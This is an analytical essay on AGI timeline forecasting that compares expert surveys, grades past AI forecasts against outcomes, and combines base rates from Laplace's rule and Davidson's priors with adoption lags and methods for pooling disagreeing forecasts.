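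The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the condition. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

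| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers and may not match any one expert's forecast.

Even the panel's conditional date for AGI is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts result. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the AI Impacts survey, has to do every task, including physical ones, for less than a person would cost. The panel's AGI can skip physical work, fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. It should arrive much sooner, but the panel's date is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for the harder milestone, even though the panel answered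 after another two and a half years of fast progress. Some difference is understandable, because the panel includes many people who don't build AI and its question was about agreement, but it would be hard to defend both dates as careful estimates.

The same experts gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. They therefore expected a gap of about twenty years between that achievement and AGI. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons expect a far shorter gap, so the two groups disagree mostly about how much success on software tests implies about other work.

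### Expected impact by 2040

The panel has answered one long-range question twice, so the two sets of answers can be compared directly to see how opinions changed. The question uses the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, the technology of a decade. Electricity is at level 8, the technology of a century, and agriculture is at level 9, the technology of a millennium. The rise of humans is at level 10.

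Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast of the level AI would reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. These figures include only people who answered both times. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much, so the small rise is the net result of larger changes in both directions. One reason for the rise may be that AI soon overtook some of the panel's benchmark forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes.

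In the spring, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, which counts as transformative AI when dated by its effect. Yet the table above shows only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference is technical, because the 35% is an average and the AGI figures are medians. Some experts may also think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI; if they don't, their forecasts are inconsistent, because they expect AGI's effect before AGI itself.

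### Predicting what the panel will say

For the AGI question, the institute asks panelists when most of them will *agree* that AGI exists. It uses a vote because it wants forecasts it can score, and AGI has no accepted test. The vote makes the question easier to settle but changes what the answer means. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so it may never hold the vote.

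In 2025 the institute misreported the answers to a similar question. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-winning novels, outcompetes any software engineer, and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario was closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

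Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees practically no chance that a majority will, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 23% of the vote thinks the candidate will almost certainly lose. Another expert might see a 45% chance that just over half the panel will choose it and a 55% chance that nobody will, which also averages about 23%. An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with any chance of a rapid majority from zero to about 45%.

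The critics also noted that a scenario can be the closest match even if most of its details don't come true. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording in November 2025. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the main problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

### Company leaders and other insiders

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, possibly closer to five. That gives a range of 2030 to 2035, and the panel's experts put the overall chance below 20% even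 by 2035.

Company leaders know about unreleased models and future spending, but they also need to attract investors and recruits. Their staff have less to gain from a dramatic forecast. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This shows that the belief extends well beyond a few executives, but we can't tell from the statement what share of employees hold it, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign. The statement concerns AI research, as does the forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Neither gives a date for AI that can do most other work.

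A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked about the speed of progress instead. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it would in six at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Superforecasters gave 8%, but 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Conditional forecasts like this last one are more useful than a date alone because they show which evidence would change the forecaster's mind. Six years of progress in two is a threefold speedup, the top of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic in October 2026.

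### Who answers, and what they know

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. People with strong views might be more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were offered payment. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger but had a 4% response rate.

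The biases that AI Impacts could measure were small. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others. Even if half of those invited had studied in Asia, correcting for this would make the average date only about a year earlier. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. A bias linked to opinion itself would be harder to detect. If the 85% who didn't answer expected the milestone ten years later, on average, than those who did, the whole field's average would be 8.5 years later than the survey's.

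A larger or more representative sample would only measure opinion more accurately. Researchers can publish a machine learning paper with detailed knowledge of one method, but forecasting when AGI will arrive requires a view on chip supply, investment and the work that people do in hundreds of other jobs. The panel offers a rough test of whether technical expertise helps. In its first three surveys, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in 408 pairings, and only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Either building AI gives people little advantage in forecasting it, or the other groups have already learned what the builders know.

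The test is weaker evidence about people with access to the most advanced systems. Only 20 of the roughly 340 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 knew something important that the others didn't, their answers would barely affect the panel's median.

Individual experts are very unsure, and they disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis of the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. Many researchers apparently don't realise how little agreement there is. When AI Impacts asked 671 of its respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% answered "a lot".

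Grace concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but notes that a group's combined judgement can be better than its members' individual guesses. Averaging can help when their errors partly cancel, but errors that most of them share, such as underestimating how quickly AI would learn mathematics, remain in the average however many people answer.

The surveys are therefore most useful for checking claims about what experts think. They show that AI researchers neither regard human-level AI as centuries away nor agree that it will arrive by 2030. Repeating the same question also reveals changes of opinion. Surveys are much less useful for choosing between 2035 and 2055. In the 2023 survey, changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved it by 69. A forecaster who relied on the 2022 survey would have had to revise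 the date by 13 years only a year later.

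## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Surveys don't show which experts to trust, but comparing the experts' past forecasts with what happened can help. Enough of those forecasts have now reached their target dates to make the comparison possible. Most of these cover one to three years and concern AI test scores, company revenue or the use of AI at work.

### How to score a forecast

To be scorable, a forecast needs a date and an outcome that people with different views would recognise. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ten-person, billion-dollar companies will appear "pretty soon", which is too vague for any event to contradict. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its expert panel when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

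The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, grades its own predictions from the year before. In October 2026 it counted two of its ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report's new list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define it. Whoever grades that prediction will have to choose a definition afterwards.

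The Brier score is a common measure of forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest, the median forecaster gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and acting autonomously, respectively. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts score 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

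A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right, but many forecasts can be checked together. Events given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

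Half of all good medians should turn out too early and half too late, so a missed median is not by itself a failure either. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same chances were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. If the automated coder arrives in January 2029, Kokotajlo's median will have been 14 months too early and Lifland's a year too late, but both ranges will have included the date. Lifland's range is much harder to get wrong because it covers more than forty years. A good scoring rule gives more credit to a narrow range that contains the answer than to a wide one.

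Forecasters should also do better than a rule that needs no expertise, such as assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked this using a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics. On the 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median answers were much more accurate than individual ones, but they did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

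### Forecasts of AI capability

The tournament's forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, which results in Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

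The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey did much better, as Epoch AI found when it compared their median answers with the results at the end of 2025.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
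| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these people found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They were probably among the most optimistic about how fast AI would improve, yet they overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks.

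The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which has a wider mix of experts, underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems. The 95% interval for its underlying success rate therefore runs from about 12% to 62%, so the score alone is weak evidence of how far off the panel was. But Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

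Todd is also on the panel and scored his own answers. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Across all the forecasts in his review, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic.

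Todd thinks he went wrong partly by treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the same size as one from 2% to 4%, when the second is a doubling. Extending the trend in log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, avoids this. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have extended FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 41% over the year. A straight line in percentage points would have given about 70% for September 2026, and one in log-odds about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the record to 24% in the last days of 2024. A log-odds line from that score would have given only 55%, so the forecast also depends on the starting score.

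Forecasts of the 80% time horizon also depended on which trend the forecaster extended. Most panellists expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time would have given 2.2 hours by December 2026. The faster doubling seen in 2025, about every four and a half months, would have given 5.7 hours, and Todd forecast six. He says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. The panel's three hours lies between the two projections.

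### A forecast that was 28 years out

The largest error is in mathematics. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, by working with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

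A median forecast can be off by 28 years and still be reasonable if the forecaster was unsure enough, but the survey's respondents probably weren't. Researchers in the earlier 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the later respondents were proportionally as unsure about this milestone, their median of 2054 implies a 10% chance by about 2029 and less than 5% by the end of 2026.

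Researchers were also wrong about less difficult problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey put theorems good enough for top mathematics journals 22 years away. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also easily meets that standard.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer, partly because its question also counted substantial help from AI. Its median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

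djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI went from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 months. No trend line would have given the right date for the Riemann hypothesis, because a famous problem is either solved or not and there was no earlier series to extend. The best available clue was the speed of progress on easier problems.

### Revenue, use and the wider economy

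Forecasters underestimated revenue even when they expected fast progress. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025 was barely half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct start would have given about $22 billion and closed 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

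Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks only one forecast in his review may prove too high, his own of $225 billion for the leading companies.

Use of AI at work also grew faster than most people expected, though the error was smaller. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Assuming no change would have been about as accurate, since the economists who track this had measured 4.1% in November 2024. The panel's median expert expects 18% of working hours in the United States to involve AI by 2030, while extending the growth between late 2024 and August 2025 along a logistic curve gives about 40%. Because these forecasts are so far apart, the 2030 result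 will test the two approaches much better than the 2025 result did.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment. Todd had written in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Professional forecasters who expected an ordinary year for the American economy in 2025 also came close, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* They predicted 2.7% inflation, which matched the figures then available, and 4.3% unemployment, though the actual rate had reached 4.6% by November. Growth was on course to be slightly above the 2% they predicted.

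### How closely events followed AI 2027

A scenario is harder to score than a probability because it describes one path out of many. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of superhuman AI in the year they thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. They grade the scenario by pace, which is how far each measure has moved as a percentage of how far they projected it would move. Their first estimate was about 65%, and in August 2026 they raised it to 70–90%. At that pace, events were about two to five months behind the scenario 16 months after publication.

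Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap was much wider, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest AI company.

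The forecasters also grade themselves, and their choices can make the grade more generous or harsher. Because their published chart of coding time horizons contained an error, progress up to early 2026 was 1.04 times as fast as the line they had meant to draw but only 0.66 times as fast as the one they printed. The printed line is the fairer test, since it was the only one readers had in 2025. The choice of average also mattered in the February grading. Averages across categories of prediction were 58–66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%.

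Even on the least favorable of these figures, the scenario came closer to what happened than most forecasts that people at the time considered sober. Its most important test is still to come, because its most dramatic events are set in 2027. The one early sign is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It suggests that events are ahead of the scenario, which surprised even Lifland and colleagues.

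### Forecasts that were too fast

Reviewing only benchmarks and revenue would make bold forecasts look more accurate than they have been. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public claims, and by September it had settled five. The only correct one was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

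These failures differ greatly in size. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, so Amodei was off by perhaps a year, while hospitals are still hiring radiologists five years after Hinton's date. The ledger's selection also favors attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are in general.

Todd suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen, which means multiplying their waiting times by one to three. In January 2025, Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 as his date for AI that beats almost everyone. The end of 2027 was then nearly three years away, so the correction could move it to as late as the end of 2033. A rule based on claims about the next few months may not hold over so long a period, and even if it does, it doesn't resolve most of the disagreement about dates.

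Older predictions of human-level AI did worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Moravec's forecast for computing speed held up, but human-level AI did not follow. Forecasts for molecular nanotechnology whose dates have passed have a similar record.

### Trend lines compared with expectations of slow change

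The table sets the two approaches side by side for each kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Extending a trend | Expecting slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and time horizons | Close for 2025; in 2026 only the faster recent trends kept up | Much too low |
| Famous mathematics problems | No series to extend | Decades too late |
| AI company revenue | Too low by a third or more in 2025 | Too low |
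| Share of work that involves AI | Not yet tested | Somewhat too low |
| American output and employment | Right so far, if the trend is the economy's own | Right so far |

Extending a trend has worked best when forecasters extended the same quantity they wanted to predict. The worst early forecasts used progress in one quantity to date a change in another. Moravec used computing speed to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and Hinton used AI's skill at reading scans to predict the end of radiology as a profession. Epoch AI's economic model GATE similarly used growth in compute to predict AI investment.

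Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think advanced AI will arrive soon, but more useful at the rate expected by people who think it will arrive later. The scores for 2025 mostly fit this. Revenue is the exception, and it suggests that customers found AI useful sooner than either group expected.

This record is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasters who underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve were mainly superforecasters, surveyed researchers and the public. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that benchmark scores may rise quickly and expect the delay to come afterwards. The small economic effect so far is also weak evidence for their view, because Todd and many others who expect rapid change predicted it too. The two camps disagree about what happens once AI can do most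 of a job, and no forecast about that can be checked yet.

Trend lines cannot settle that disagreement either. A rule that extends the economy's past growth will be right every year until growth changes, and then it will be badly wrong. The same rule would have been just as accurate in the years before the industrial revolution.

### How much the record can prove

These questions provide fewer independent results than their number suggests. If five medians were independent and well judged, the chance that all five would be too low is one in 32. But most of the capability forecasts made in early 2025 depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Anyone who wrongly expected it to end would be too low on all five, so five low forecasts are hardly stronger evidence than one. The revenue forecasts are also linked, because a few companies account for nearly all the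 growth.

The period is also short. The oldest forecasts with a full set of scores date from 2022, and nobody can yet score a median forecast of 2047 or 2050. A forecaster could have been right about 2025 because they expected a burst of progress that soon fades, or wrong because they expected a slow start to a much larger change.

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far done little to show who is right about the longer term. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation in its 2022 tournament between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risks of the coming century. The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters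 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

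## Combining the estimates into one forecast

Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whether to trust trend lines or adoption history over several decades, so a careful forecast has to use both. One way is to start with the base rate at which comparable efforts succeed, adjust for evidence the base rate leaves out, and then add the time adoption will take.

### A base rate from 70 years without success

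Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have happened. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success next year is 1 in 72. The chance of success within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

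The result depends slightly on how the forecaster divides up time, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Counting the same record as seven failed decades gives 11%, and counting it as 840 failed months gives 12.5%. The choice matters more when the record is short. After one decade without an earthquake, the rule puts the chance of one in the next decade at 33% if a trial is a decade, and 48% if it is a year.

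A more serious problem is that the rule gives the very first trial a 50% chance. Someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within ten years with 91% confidence. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, instead looked at how long other ambitious research goals had taken. He put the first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300. In the simplest version of his method,

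chance of success in the next t trials = t ÷ (M + n + t)

where n is the number of failures so far and M is the number of trials in which the forecaster would originally have expected success with even odds. Laplace's rule sets M at 1. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 sets it at 299, and the chance for the next ten years falls to 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%.

| First-year chance | AGI within ten years, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
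|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The later start is reasonable for someone who thinks early researchers had no chance, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable only around 2000. Starting later more than doubles the estimate from Laplace's rule but hardly changes the others. If AGI looked hard from the start, 70 years of failure are unsurprising and lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A very low forecast therefore requires a prior belief that AGI is extremely difficult.

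### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the compute of the largest training run, as a trial. He assumed that research effort normally grows 4.3% a year and that AI research effort grows 11%, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. For compute, his central assumptions imply an M of about 27 orders of magnitude. Developers had covered about 21 of these by Grok 4 in 2025, counting from the compute a dollar could buy in 1956.

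The table applies his central assumptions to the next ten years, using the growth rates for chip output and training compute from earlier sections.

| What counts as a trial | So far | Next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Research effort, in ordinary years | 174 | 25 | 5% |
| Compute, growing 2.5-fold a year | 21 orders of magnitude | 4 | 8% |
| Compute, growing 5-fold a year | 21 orders of magnitude | 7 | 13% |

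In 2021 Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted years of research, 8% for researchers and 15% for compute, and settled on 8% overall. Compute has since grown much faster than he allowed for. His cautious assumption implied that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 nearly reached that in mid-2025.

Critics object to treating research as a series of trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule treats attempts as independent, whereas new technology builds on earlier technology. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial. Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after about 50 years its yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of his own.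 This result holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. By 2026 there is a good deal of evidence about that, so the base rate should be only a starting point.

### Using each piece of evidence once

Davidson deliberately left all evidence about what AI can do out of his base rate, so a forecaster can adjust that rate for benchmark scores, time horizons and expert opinion without counting them twice. But the 13% in the table already reflects growth in compute, so raising it because compute is growing quickly would count that growth twice.

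Sources can also rely on the same evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts both start at 10% and evidence moves each to 25%. If their evidence is independent, someone who hears from both should go to 50%, because each expert's evidence triples the odds. If both experts read the same chart, the right answer is still 25%.

Most lines of evidence about when advanced AI will arrive are partly dependent on one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes trends in compute, benchmarks and task length as independent lines of evidence that justify more confidence when they agree. But growth in compute helps to drive the other two, and many of the forecasters who might provide a further check have seen METR's results. Agreement among the three trends should therefore raise confidence much less than it would if they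 were independent.

### Adding the adoption lag

The next step is to add the stages:

date of radical change = date of capability + adoption lag

The grid below is an illustration, not a forecast. Its capability dates are 2027, the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher; 2032, the median from METR's simpler model of automated AI research; and 2050, the expert panel's conditional median for AGI. Its adoption lags are three years for AI to hold half of all jobs by filling vacancies, 15 years for home internet access to rise from 10% to 90%, and about 40 years for factories to become half-electrified after Edison's power station opened.

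| Capability arrives | 3-year lag | 15-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 | 2042 | 2067 |
| 2032 | 2035 | 2047 | 2072 |
| 2050 | 2053 | 2065 | 2090 |

The first two rows give dates for the automation of AI research, so their lags must also include any delay before AI can do other work. That makes 2030 and 2035 hard to reach unless automated research leads to general capability almost immediately.

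The lag affects the forecast more than the capability date does. Going from the shortest lag to the longest moves the forecast by 37 years, while going from the earliest capability date to the latest moves it by 23. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the lag accounts for about 70% of the variance.

Adding the medians gives the wrong answer. The median capability date is 2032 and the median lag is 15 years, which add up to 2047, but the median of the nine dates is 2053. This happens because both inputs can be much further above their medians than below them. The latest capability date is 18 years after the median, while the earliest is only five years before it. Unlike means, medians of lopsided distributions generally don't add. A forecaster with full distributions can draw a capability date and a lag at random, add them, repeat this thousands of times and take the median of the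 results. Using a single best guess for the lag would make the range too narrow, the same mistake that *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* found in Cotra's growth rates.

Random draws also need to allow for any correlation between the capability date and the adoption lag. If capability arrives late, businesses will have had decades to reorganise around weaker AI, so the remaining lag may be short. Pairing the earliest capability date with the longest lag, the middle date with the middle lag, and the latest date with the shortest lag gives 2067, 2047 and 2053, a much narrower range than the full grid. If whatever brings capability early also makes AI easy to adopt, the earliest date goes with the shortest lag and the latest with the longest, which gives 2030, 2047 and 2090.

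### If better AI shortens the lag

The pace of adoption is fixed in the grid, but better AI might speed it up. Suppose the pace doubles every five years after the capability arrives. A 40-year lag then shrinks to about 14 years, a 15-year lag to eight, and a three-year lag to two and a half. The lags now span only 11 years, so the capability date becomes the larger source of disagreement.

AI may not be able to speed up every step. If 20 of the 40 years go to court cases, elections and other processes that people won't hurry, and these have to happen one after another, the lag can't fall below 20 years. We can't estimate from the adoption record how much of the lag is fixed in this way, because no earlier technology could install itself.

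### Pooling forecasts that disagree

Suppose two forecasters think the three capability dates are equally likely but disagree about adoption. One gives the three-year lag a 70% chance and the other gives it 10%. The only dates in the grid before 2040 are 2030 and 2035, so the first forecaster's chance of radical change by 2040 is 47% and the second's is 7%.

Averaging the probabilities gives 27%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that this is the right method when one forecaster has a sound model and nobody knows which forecaster it is. But averaging can produce a misleading median. If one model places the transformation between 2028 and 2034 and the other places it between 2050 and 2080, the averaged cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2034 and stays there until 2050. Any year in between could be reported as the median, although both models rule those years out. Showing both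 ranges is more informative.

Averaging the log-odds gives 20%. This method is far more sensitive to extreme answers than averaging the probabilities. If the second forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 7%, the average probability would be 23%, but the log-odds method would give only 3%. This sensitivity improves the forecast if the extreme answer reflects real knowledge, but makes it worse if the forecaster is overconfident.

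Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into before 2035, 2035 to 2060, and after 2060 or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The figures can be scaled up to total 100%, but then the chance for one period depends on whether anyone asked about the others. Commenters on the essay point out that log-odds averages have nevertheless been more accurate on single yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. Few of those results are much help in judging forecasts for dates decades away.

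A third option is to give more weight to forecasters or models with better records. Davidson applies this to base rates. If someone starts with equal confidence in first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020 should change the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The 1 in 10 estimate loses most of its weight because that failure would have been unlikely if the estimate were correct.

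Records of AI forecasts are harder to use this way because they mostly cover the first stage. If the faster forecaster got three times the weight for having predicted benchmarks well, the pooled chance would rise from 27% to 37%, even though the two forecasters disagree only about adoption. Weighting forecasters separately for each stage makes more sense, but a lag from one forecast can't always be used in another. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast long lags for AI that still needs human supervision, so adding those lags to someone else's date for AI that needs no supervision would produce a forecast neither side holds.

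### Choosing what to compare AI with

Every step so far depends on a comparison class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Davidson considered several for the base rate. Technologies that a serious research field is trying to build suggested a first-year chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. If each year counts as one trial, that gives a 3–8% chance of AGI within ten years. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested a first-year chance of 1 in 170, or 4% within ten years. He considered this class the least relevant, although it had the best data. The choice of class matters even more for the lag, where comparing AI with electric motors instead of new employees moves the date by 37 years.

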